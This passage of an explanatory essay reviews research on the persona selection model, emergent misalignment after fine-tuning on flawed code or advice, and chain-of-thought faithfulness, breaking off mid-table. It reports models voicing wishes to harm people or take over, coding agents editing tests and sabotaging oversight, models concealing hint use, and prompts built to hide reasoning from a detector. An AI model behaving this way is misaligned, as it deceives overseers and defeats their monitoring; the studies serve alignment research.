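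On the idealisation view, a perfect fitness-seeker can help explain why training favours cheating, even if no real agent is one. The idealisation isolates the influence of selection by ignoring pre-training and reflection. But nobody knows where it stops being a good approximation, and it may well fail for an agent that reflects on its aims.

Interpretationists regard motives as patterns in what a system would do, including in situations that nobody has yet created. Mallen and Shlegeris come close to this when they describe motives as a model of an AI's inputs and outputs, with no claim about its mechanisms. On this view, an agent that seeks reward differs from a schemer even if nobody runs an honest test, because the two would respond to it differently. The shutdown results suggest that "it wants to survive" is a poor description of Gemini 2.5 Pro, since its compliance rose from 7% to 100%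 when the instructions changed. "It does what it takes to be its most important task" predicts those results better. If no motive predicts a system's behaviour well, an interpretationist can conclude that there is no fact about what it wants.

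## How well the persona story predicts AI assistants

A persona is a character, with traits and aims, that a language model can simulate in text. The persona selection model is a causal story that explains an AI assistant's behaviour by the character it plays. Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah published it at Anthropic in February 2026. They call it a mental model they have found useful and say they are unsure how complete it is. They don't claim the idea is original, and others had discussed it since at least 2022.

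### Two claims and a rule

According to the persona story, pre-training teaches a language model to simulate many characters, because predicting text often requires it. For example, to continue a scene in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, the model has to represent what David wants. On this account, post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users mainly interact with it. To predict what an AI assistant will do, we should therefore ask what the Assistant would do.

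The story also comes with a rule for predicting the effects of training. If developers train a model to give output y to input x, we ask what sort of character would say y in response to x, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character. Anthropic describes this as updating a probability distribution over personas, with each training example as evidence. In symbols,

P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, persona) × P(persona)

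Suppose that a user asks for ordinary code, and the answer in the training data contains an unexplained security flaw. With invented numbers for three possible characters, the rule gives these probabilities:

| Character | Before training | Chance of adding such a flaw | After one example | After three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and helpful | 94% | 1% | 37% | 0.04% |
| Careless | 5% | 20% | 39% | 16% |
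| Malicious | 1% | 60% | 24% | 84% |

After one example, the character is more likely to be careless than malicious, because malicious characters were rare to begin with. Each further example raises the probability of whichever character adds flaws most often. If the user had asked for a security flaw, all three characters would have supplied one about equally often, and the probabilities would hardly have changed.

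Taken literally, the formula makes the malicious character nearly certain after thousands of examples, but real models trained on that many still give harmless answers most of the time. Anthropic thinks it is somewhat too strong to treat fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) as only this kind of updating. The formula therefore predicts the direction of a change in behaviour better than its size.

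### From bad code to bad character

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers containing security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect in subjects other than code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, such as health and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned models on these answers and tested them on 44 prompts, one of which asked what the model would do as ruler of the world. Only the models trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned. One trained on bad car advice, for example,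 suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, so they take the result as a sign that the training draws on something already in the model. Some of the misaligned models' chains of thought contained references to a "bad boy" persona.

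In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in four smaller, openly available models. They fine-tuned the models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then asked eight open-ended questions 30 times each. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were coherent but misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% when the models had learned from good advice on the same subjects.

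According to the persona story, all this happens because people who give harmful advice tend to be malicious, subversive or sarcastic in other ways too. A simpler explanation is that training on harmful text makes a model produce more harmful text of every kind.

Inoculation prompting helps distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers train the model on the same insecure code but change the users' requests to ask for it explicitly. Anthropic reports that the resulting model does not become broadly misaligned. It compares this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to be a bully. The insecure code is the same in both versions, so the simpler explanation wrongly predicts the same result.

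However, inoculation has another possible explanation that doesn't involve characters. The new request may act as a cue, so that the model learns to write insecure code only when asked. The persona story would be more convincing if inoculation worked equally well with a request that excused the flaw without asking for it, for instance by saying that the code was for a lesson on security.

The coding agent that edits its tests may be a milder case. Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real programming problems. The models scored 0% on the main test of misalignment but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. This fits the idea that a character who edits the tests is dishonest but not malicious. The same rule could also have explained a broader change, so the result supports it only weakly.

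### Features that control misbehaviour

Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the features in the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. Out of 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 that had become more active and steered the original model with each one. They kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment and only then worked out what these features responded to.

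The strongest feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to GPT-4o's activations caused misalignment, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. Several other features related to sarcasm.

This is good evidence because the researchers first chose the features by their effects on behaviour, without looking for villains, so the search could have turned up something unrelated to character. The toxic persona feature also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although behavioural tests showed no misalignment at that level.

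Persona vectors give similar evidence for particular traits. A persona vector is a pattern of activations that encodes a trait such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. According to Anthropic, researchers can induce the trait by adding the vector to the model's activations. Training data, instructions and examples in the prompt can all strengthen or weaken the same vector. We would expect this if training changes a model's character in much the same way as a prompt.

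Vetter and colleagues tested about 30 candidate features in each of four models, and about one in five caused misalignment. In Gemma 3 27B, a feature related to "evil" or uncensored assistants produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% for fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect in the three models where they were tested, so the misalignment is unlikely to be a side effect of disturbing the network.

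But a feature that can cause misalignment isn't necessarily what caused it in a fine-tuned model. The features that rose most after fine-tuning were not the ones that induced the most misalignment when added. In Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, subtracting the feature that best induced misalignment did not reliably remove the misalignment caused by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have caused misalignment through other features, which could still represent personas.

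Misalignment is also easy to reverse. When Wang and colleagues gave a model trained on insecure code about 120 examples of secure code, its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. On the persona story, a few good answers are enough to bring back a helpful character that the model can still simulate. But the misalignment might equally be easy to reverse because brief fine-tuning makes only shallow changes.

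### What the story predicted and what it explained afterwards

Anthropic's post appeared after most of this evidence. A co-author says in the comments that emergent misalignment persuaded him, and many others, to take personas more seriously. Because that result was a reason for adopting the persona story, it cannot also count as an advance prediction. The post likewise explains inoculation prompting, the toxic persona feature and persona vectors after the fact.

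A critic in the comments on Anthropic's post objects that the persona story could have explained the opposite results just as well. Most people who write insecure code are badly trained and mean no harm, so if the fine-tuned model had stayed harmless, supporters could have said the story predicted that too. The critic wants surprising predictions that people record before they know the result.

The author replies that the training examples do not look like ordinary mistakes. By his estimate, about one in six gives every user of a computer full access to a file without being asked to. He adds that the story requires only that malicious behaviour become more common than it was before training. In the invented example, the malicious character's probability rises from 1% to 24% after one flaw, though a careless character remains more likely.

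He also says that he wouldn't have treated the absence of emergent misalignment as strong evidence against the story. This may sound like an unfair test, but it can be consistent. Suppose that broad misbehaviour had a 30% chance of appearing if the story was right and a 2% chance if it was wrong. Its appearance would favour the story by

0.30 / 0.02 = 15 to 1,

while its absence would count against the story by only

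0.98 / 0.70 = 1.4 to 1.

The difficulty is that nobody can choose these numbers fairly after seeing the result. On this point the critic is right.

In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and claimed that the United States had 38 states. People who use such names are far more likely to be from the nineteenth century than the average writer is. Even the critic finds it a stretch to imagine a modern community that uses them for fun. The persona story again explained the result afterwards, but it would have had more difficulty explaining the opposite result.

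The persona story comes closest to a successful prediction about role models. Anthropic recommends adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training data, because the Assistant is an AI and the model will draw on what it has learned about how AIs behave. Tice and colleagues (2026) found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pre-training data made the finished assistant behave worse, and that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. The post's author says he finished the original draft before their paper came out. If that draft already contained the recommendation, it was a prediction that came true, although the general idea was not new.

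The tests published since then vary in how much they show. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) claims direct support for the persona story because probes of the activations detect emotion equally well before and after post-training. The story does predict this, but any model that has learned to predict emotional writing probably represents emotion, whether or not it later plays a character.

Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. But when a language model rewrote the same content as questions and answers, fine-tuning on those did cause it, even in other models.

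The persona story can explain the difference. A villainous answer to a user's question is evidence of the Assistant's own character, while a villain's speech in a novel is only weak evidence of it. Vetter and colleagues conclude that either the question-and-answer form or the style of model-written text mattered. If the persona story is right, similar answers written by people should also cause misalignment. If only model-written answers do, the rule about characters leaves out something important.

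### When no character would behave like that

AI assistants sometimes behave in ways that don't resemble any likely character. Some have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, even though they could solve much harder maths problems. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out privately that this was correct, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Researchers have also found strings of near-nonsense that make models comply with requests they would normally refuse.

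Anthropic answers that the language model is simulating the Assistant, but badly. It compares the model to an author whose character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may want the character to be wrong or may not know the right temperature, but either way is still writing a character. Only behaviour comparable to using the numbers in the dialogue to send the reader a coded message would count against the persona story.

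The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a way to judge answers like this. He thought scientists could reasonably protect a theory from awkward results if their changes led to new predictions and some of these turned out to be right. He called a line of research progressive if its changes kept doing this, and degenerating if they only explained away failures. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, astronomers suggested that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be. In 1846 they found Neptune close to that position. They later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, but never found it.

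The claim that a language model simulated the Assistant badly could explain away any failure, but it can also lead to predictions. If the model says 9.11 is larger than 9.9 because of its own limits, it should make the same mistake when it writes dialogue for a maths teacher in a story. If only the Assistant made the mistake, poor mathematical ability would not explain it.

Anthropic's more specific guess about the "3 + 5 = 8" reversal is that the model may have learned that the Assistant is knowledgeable but answers "No" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions, perhaps because they look like trick questions. If so, telling the model that the question isn't a trick should make the reversal less common.

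The nonsense strings are harder for the persona story to explain. Researchers find many of them by searching for text that makes a reply begin with something like "Sure". Anthropic thinks that the string corrupts the simulation just enough to produce this opening, and that the model then continues as a compliant character would. If so, replacing the opening with a refusal should remove most of the string's effect. One commenter suggests instead that the string acts as evidence about the Assistant's character, such as that it is eager to please. Another mentions an explanation that doesn't involve characters, based on an unproven theory that networks store unrelated concepts in overlapping patterns, which an unusual string can exploit.

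Anthropic offers its answer as a hypothesis. Until someone tests predictions like these, the hypothesis does more to protect the persona story than to support it. But the story is testable, and Anthropic derives at least one clear prediction from it. Developers who want a model to keep its instructions secret could train it to say that it has no instructions, which is a lie, or that it can't reveal them. The persona story predicts that training the model to deny having instructions will make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things.

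The greater risk to testability is that almost anything can count as a persona. In Anthropic's account, the Assistant can vary with context, learn new skills and sometimes drop out of character. A commenter points out that even an AI obsessed with making paperclips is a familiar character from science fiction. If someone can choose any character, and change it for each conversation, they can explain any behaviour after the fact.

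A stricter definition of "persona" would help test the story. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents. The speaker's manner may change from work to home, but their values must stay the same, so the persona and the situation together predict what they do. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) similarly suggests that many characters a model can play may not be personas, because they lack a stable profile that we could recognise again. Under either definition, large changes in an assistant's values between similar conversations would count against the story.

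### Who, if anyone, is behind the Assistant

Suppose that we knew everything about the Assistant's character. Whether the AI system could still surprise us depends on whether anything else in it has aims. Anthropic describes a range of views:

- On the shoggoth view, which takes its name from a fictional alien monster, the language model has aims of its own and plays the Assistant only when this suits them. It could stop at any time.
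- On the actor view, another human-like persona plays the Assistant and may distort the part.
- On the router view, a simple mechanism chooses which persona to play. It might, for example, keep switching to whichever persona holds the user's attention, even if none of the personas wants attention.
- On the narrative view, the model simulates a whole story, which may turn out badly for the Assistant without the Assistant intending it.
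- On the operating system view, the model is a neutral simulator, and all the aims belong to the characters.

On the router view, a system could deceive people without playing a dishonest character. Suppose a model can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it might play an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob, who really doesn't know, whenever the subject comes up. One commenter proposes training a probe on the Assistant's lies and checking whether it also detects this switching. If it didn't, a search for dishonest characters could miss some deception.

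There are two main reasons to expect the Assistant to account for most of an AI system's behaviour. First, if post-training mostly brings out abilities that the model already has, new aims have little opportunity to develop. Second, reusing a character is an easy way for a network to learn what developers want, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. But neural networks can learn to pursue goals without characters to draw on, as programs that taught themselves chess did. The persona story may become less complete as developers do more reinforcement learning. Anthropic's impression is that the story did not become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

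A coin-flip experiment makes it hard to believe that a post-trained model is only a neutral simulator. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a person offers two tasks and flips a coin to choose between them. Heads meant calculating the chance that two dice add up to 7, one of the tasks Claude likes most. Tails meant writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply, one of the tasks it likes least. The message stopped just before the result.

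The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Anthropic then tried 50 variations of the test, using five preferred and five unwanted tasks and swapping the sides of the coin. The model systematically favoured the side that led to the preferred task, while the version before post-training usually gave each side a probability of about 50%.

This is surprising because the model was writing the person's words and not the Assistant's. An accurate simulator should have treated the coin as fair. Supporters of several views can still explain the result:

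| View | Explanation of the coin flips |
|---|---|
| Shoggoth | The language model has acquired preferences like the Assistant's |
| Narrative | The model has learned to predict stories in which events go as the Assistant would like |
| Operating system | The Assistant's traits have leaked into the other text that the model writes |

The experiment is therefore evidence against an extreme version of the operating system view, but it doesn't distinguish among the remaining views. A follow-up could put the coin flip in a story about a character who wants the opposite result from the Assistant. If the Assistant's preference still decided the flip, leakage from one character into another would have to be strong, and the shoggoth and narrative views would become more plausible.

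Other evidence is mixed. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue format, it wrote computer code, as if the request were part of a data file. This suggests that the model has no steady aims outside conversations. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the start of a recipe for anthrax, also outside a conversation, it always changed the subject.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that post-trained models can recognise when they are producing their own text, while models before post-training cannot. It interprets this as recognition of the Assistant, which would give the Assistant a special status among the characters a model can play. The finding fits a model whose only "self" is the Assistant, but a shoggoth that had played the Assistant for long enough might also recognise it.

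Some critics think the persona story makes AI systems sound too human. One commenter on Anthropic's post notes that a language model can write a whole file of code in one pass without tiring, then start its next session with no memory of it. Another expects heavy reinforcement learning to distort the Assistant until it no longer resembles any character in the original training text. The post's author replies that many worrying behaviours, such as seeking power, could come either from a bad Assistant or from something behind it, and that the two are hard to tell apart.

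### What follows if the story keeps working

A realist should believe the parts of the persona story that experiments have isolated. Networks learn features for kinds of character during pre-training, and changing some of these features changes how an assistant behaves. There is weaker evidence that a single Assistant produces all this behaviour. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* raises the possibility that post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers. If so, the features would be real, but the question "what would the Assistant do?" might not always have one answer.

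Anthropic describes the persona story as a useful mental model, which sounds instrumentalist. An instrumentalist would be satisfied if the story helped developers choose training data, whatever was going on in the network. But this makes advance predictions especially important, and researchers have made few of them using the story. Its explanations of older results add little support.

On the idealisation view, it doesn't matter that networks only roughly follow the formula for updating beliefs about a character. Assuming that they follow it exactly isolates one real influence, which is what a training example implies about the speaker. Inoculation prompting suggests that this influence is strong. Like the ideal gas law, the persona story would then apply only within limits. It already seems to work poorly for nonsense strings, and Anthropic thinks it could also fail for systems trained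 in settings no human has experienced, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor readings.

If ascribing beliefs and desires to the Assistant predicts behaviour well enough, interpretationists will say that the Assistant really has them. The coin flips complicate this, because one of the Assistant's preferences also showed up in someone else's words. An interpretationist might therefore ascribe the preference to the language model as a whole. They would see less reason to worry about an actor who would play the Assistant the same way in every possible situation. No behaviour could reveal such an actor, so an interpretationist would say there was nothing more to discover, while a realist would still want to look inside the network.

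## When a model's stated reasoning is inaccurate but informative

A model's chain of thought can be a report of how the model reached its answer, and that report may be false. It can also help produce the answer, as sums on scrap paper help a person do a calculation. Suppose the coding agent writes, "The expected value looks wrong, so I will update the test." If it really edited the test because it couldn't repair the function, the sentence is false as a report. But the agent reads its own text as it continues, so writing the sentence may still have helped cause the edit.

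The online essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* draws the two possibilities as causal graphs:

question → chain of thought → answer

chain of thought ← actual reasoning → answer

A model's answer may depend on the reasoning it writes out, or the answer and the text may both come from earlier reasoning. If both come from earlier reasoning, the text could be an accurate report even though changing it would not change the answer. If the answer depends on the text, the text could still mislead a reader, for example if the model hid a second argument in its choice of words. Researchers have used "faithful" for both accuracy and causal influence, but the two need different tests.

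### Hints that change the answer

Accuracy is hard to test because nobody fully knows how a large model reaches its answers. Researchers get round this by creating cases in which they know one of the causes:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
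4. Check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 in this way. When the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time on average and R1 39% of the time. In relative terms, Claude's rate was 44% lower on harder questions than on easier ones, and R1's was 32% lower. The researchers also trained models on tasks whose scoring had loopholes. The models learned to exploit the loopholes but in most cases almost never said so.

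METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) points out that the basic test is flawed because a model can switch to the right answer by luck. When METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same multiple-choice questions twice, without hints, the model corrected 16 of its 52 wrong answers on the second attempt.

Suppose that a model gets 100 questions wrong, then uses a hint on 50 of them and mentions it every time. If it also corrects about 15 of the other 50 by chance, the test will show

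50 / (50 + 15) ≈ 77%

faithfulness, although the true figure is 100%. The distortion is worse if the model uses the hint less often. Anthropic later corrected for random guessing, but METR points out that a model may first rule out some of the options, which makes a lucky guess more likely. The exact rates are therefore uncertain. Guessing is a less plausible explanation of the training experiment, because those models had learned to exploit the loopholes.

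### Contradictions without a hint

Models also give unreliable accounts of their reasoning on ordinary questions. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models to compare two things and then reversed the question, so that "yes" could not be right for both versions. For one pair of films, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered "yes" 25 times out of 25 to one version and 23 times out of 25 to the other. It supported the two answers by giving different release dates for one of the films.

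The researchers used 7,400 such pairs and collected ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model was much less accurate on one version than the other and its errors matched a general leaning towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unfaithful on 16.3% of pairs without extended thinking and 3.2% with a small thinking allowance. The rate rose again with a large allowance, partly because the model invented reasons for answers where it had previously admitted that it didn't know.

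Each piece of reasoning may look sensible by itself, and the contradiction appears only when someone compares the two. Arcuschin and colleagues think it more likely that the model chose its answer first and then made up the reasons, partly because probes could detect some of the bias in the activations before the reasoning began. But contradictions don't prove this. As the researchers acknowledge, different wording might lead a model to recall different facts, which then determine its answer.

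Some of these cases look more like mistakes than invented reasons. In 84% of the unfaithful pairs examined for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking, the model sometimes gave the same reasoning for both versions of the question but failed to reverse its final "yes" or "no".

### Carrying the one

Anthropic's interpretability work let researchers compare a model's report with some of what happened inside the network. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, which trace how features inside a model influence its output. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises what the researchers found when the model added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps.

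When Claude added two numbers, one path through its network estimated the size of the sum, while another worked out the last digit. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, for example, and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9, writing 5 and carrying the 1.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without that guide. If so, the false report is more like a person's mistake than a lie or an idealisation, because it involves no intention to deceive, and nothing suggests that the model knew the account was false and used it to simplify.

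The school method still predicts the right sum, since any correct method does. It is less useful for predicting mistakes. A child who forgets to carry the 1 will answer 85, but a model whose estimate is too high could answer 105.

If the model had written out the column addition before answering, carrying the 1 might have been part of the calculation. The same words can therefore be accurate when the model writes them while calculating, even if they would be false as an explanation given afterwards.

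In other cases, the working itself was suspect. When Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led to that answer. The failure to find the calculation is weaker evidence than the backward reasoning, because Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of what the network computes.

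### Making the hint harder to use

METR suspected that models left hints out of their reasoning because the hints were easy to use. A model can take in "the answer is A" in one forward pass, a single run through the network's layers to produce the next piece of text, so it doesn't need to write anything about the hint. But if a hint requires several steps of calculation, the model may have to work through them in its chain of thought.

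To test this, METR collected 199 hard maths problems with whole-number answers, so that lucky guesses were very unlikely. It tested each model only on problems that model had failed in all ten attempts. It then wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was disguised as a note about a code change and gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The model had to count the phrase's 54 characters and add 4,002 to get 4,056.

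METR measured the difficulty of a clue by how likely the model was to solve it without writing anything first. It called a clue trivial if that probability was at least 99%, and said the clue required a chain of thought if the probability was 1% or less. All three Anthropic hints that METR reused were trivial for the models in the study, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B.

METR also used two standards of faithfulness. The strict standard required the model to acknowledge the clue. The relaxed standard could also be met by showing every major step of the reasoning, even if the model lied about where the steps came from. For a clue that says "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", the standards give these results:

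| What the model writes | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| A dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, and it then adds 7 to get 23 | Unfaithful | Faithful |
| The image containing the clue seems to indicate 23 | Faithful | Faithful |
| Divine inspiration gave it the answer 23 | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |

The models were unreliable by the strict standard, even on difficult clues, but they were almost always faithful by the relaxed standard when the clue required a chain of thought. In 21,272 such runs, METR found only three where a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue, and METR may have mislabelled those three.

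METR then tested whether an observer could tell that a model had used a clue. It gave OpenAI's o3 the maths problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. The models often failed to mention trivial clues, but o3 still identified about 99% of the cases where they used one.

If a model gives the right answer to a very hard problem without a convincing solution, it probably got the answer from somewhere else. An observer can notice the missing steps even if the model never mentions using a clue. The stated reasoning is therefore evidence about how the model got its answer, even when that reasoning is inaccurate.

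The detector's accuracy may not carry over to ordinary use. The runs with clues used problems that the model couldn't solve, while the runs without clues used problems it could sometimes solve, so o3 could have been responding partly to signs of difficulty. METR also had to tell the models to use the clues, which they often ignored otherwise. At the measured rates, if only one run in a thousand used a clue, about 39 out of 40 alarms would be false.

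METR worked with the company Gray Swan to find prompts that would make the models hide their reasoning. One prompt told the model to talk like a caveman and claim that it felt the answers from trees and stars. The model followed the prompt, but still wrote out the arithmetic between its remarks about the stars. None of the prompts defeated the detector, though they made the text so strange that it may have been easier to catch. METR did not train models to conceal their reasoning, which might work better than prompting.

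### Is the text an explanation?

*The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* predates these experiments and criticises an older kind of test. In that test, researchers altered a model's chain of thought, for example by inserting a mistake, and checked whether its answer followed the altered text. If it didn't, they counted the reasoning as unfaithful.

The essay compares this to taking control of someone's voice, making them say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and then returning control before they name the main language of Paris. "French" is true, but it would count as unfaithful on the test because it contradicts the reasoning the experimenter made them say. Larger models did worse on such tests, and the researchers suspected this was partly because larger models could more often answer without the written reasoning.

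This is a good objection to treating causal dependence on the text as a test of honesty. The essay's other main point is that we shouldn't expect a model to list every influence, since people also leave things out when they explain their decisions. That is true, but it doesn't excuse the models in the hint experiments, which left out the factor that had changed their answer rather than abstracting away a minor influence.

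*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a 2025 paper by Fazl Barez and other researchers associated with Oxford, took a more sceptical view. The evidence for this view includes the many published examples of unfaithful reasoning. Its position is closer to METR's than it might seem, because a text can fail to explain an answer and still contain enough clues for an observer to work out part of what happened. METR itself recommends treating the chain of thought as a tool that the model uses, not as a story about its reasoning.

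### Does reading the explanation improve predictions?

Another test of an explanation is whether it helps people predict what the model will do in related cases, a property researchers call counterfactual simulatability. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that says it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". That would be a poor policy, but if the description is accurate, a reader can predict when the model will refuse too much or too little.

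*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-phase test in which an observer sees a question, the model's answer and a related question. The observer predicts the model's answer to the related question, first without the model's explanation and then with it. The improvement measures how much the explanation helped.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the improvement as a share of the greatest improvement possible:

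gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises an observer's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. A negative gain means the explanation made predictions worse.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Most of the questions came from real records, and the two in each pair differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. Five models, some of them among the 18, acted as observers. The gain ranged from 11% to 36.5% across models. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they used chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users.

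Mayne and colleagues call this a measure of faithfulness, but strictly it measures how useful an explanation is for prediction. To test whether the benefit came from self-knowledge, they replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family.

| Family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
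| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

A model's own explanation was consistently better than another model's, which suggests that it contained some information the other model lacked. But the other model's explanation still provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit, so most of the value came from having a plausible reason for the answer, whichever model supplied it. Some of the other model's reasons may also have been true of the first model, since models that give the same answer may reach it in similar ways.

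Despite the average gain, the explanation led all five observers to predict the wrong answer in roughly 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The average gain was only 6% on moral dilemmas, compared with 43% on questions about diabetes.

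Other results from 2026 are mixed. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, set a similar task for people and language models, and Mayne and colleagues describe the results as positive. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that two Qwen models' explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts gave observers no benefit. Training the models to explain themselves helped weaker observers but made stronger ones less accurate, because the models gave confident and specific predictions that were often wrong.

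The difference may be due to the tasks. A prediction about heart disease depends on a few listed features, and a sensible explanation will usually mention some of the right ones. Strange mistakes in open conversation are often what people most want a model to explain, but they could have many causes.

Researchers can also reward a model for explanations that improve predictions. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this using hints such as a professor's opinion. The model earned a reward if an observer who read its reasoning could predict how it would answer without the hint. The training discouraged the model from misreporting whether it had relied on the hint, but not from relying on it.

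They scored the observer's ability to detect the influence of hints by

G = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

so an observer who always said "influenced" would score zero. Training raised the score by about 35 points. On more general changes to the question, however, the observer's accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and the improvement did not carry over to hints that argued *against* an answer. The training seems to have taught the models to admit one kind of influence much more than it taught them to describe their reasoning in general.

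### Which internal states can reach the text

A model can report only what it is able to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the internal states that meet this condition, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they found a pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to say the word, now or later. To do so, they calculated the average effect of small changes at one layer on the final layer:

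J = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(layer, t)]

Here h stands for the activations, t for a position in the text, and t′ for the same position or a later one. E is the average over a thousand varied texts, so the patterns reflect the model's general disposition to produce a word rather than what fits one particular text.

The researchers asked the model to think of a sport and found the pattern for "soccer" just before it answered "Soccer". When they replaced this pattern with the one for "rugby", it answered "Rugby". They also found patterns for steps that the model never wrote down. When the model completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, it first activated the pattern for "spider". Replacing that pattern with the one for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6.

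These patterns typically accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. Much of the rest affected behaviour, but the model could not report it. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

| Task | After the change |
|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Says French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Names Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez |
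| Continue the passage | Still writes fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Still notices an inserted French sentence |

The model was still using the fact that the passage was in Spanish, but its report no longer matched what it was doing. This kind of mismatch can occur without dishonesty, since the report and the writing depended on different internal states.

This may help explain the arithmetic case. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the patterns for 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in that order. A model may therefore be able to report its intermediate results but not how it computed them. That is an inference from two different studies, and nobody has yet shown that it explains the false account of carrying the 1.

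A model may not report something even when it can. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes found patterns for "fake" or "fictional" during tests of a model's behaviour, even when the model did not report suspecting a test. Their method covers only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, so it could also miss some states that the model can describe in a phrase.

In another experiment, they suppressed the most active of these patterns while the model solved school maths problems. Its performance suffered much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. They suggest that writing the steps down meant the model did not have to hold them internally.

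### What an inaccurate report supports

If the coding agent has cheated and its chain of thought gives the wrong reason, what an observer can still learn from it depends on the question they want to answer.

| Question | What the text supports |
|---|---|
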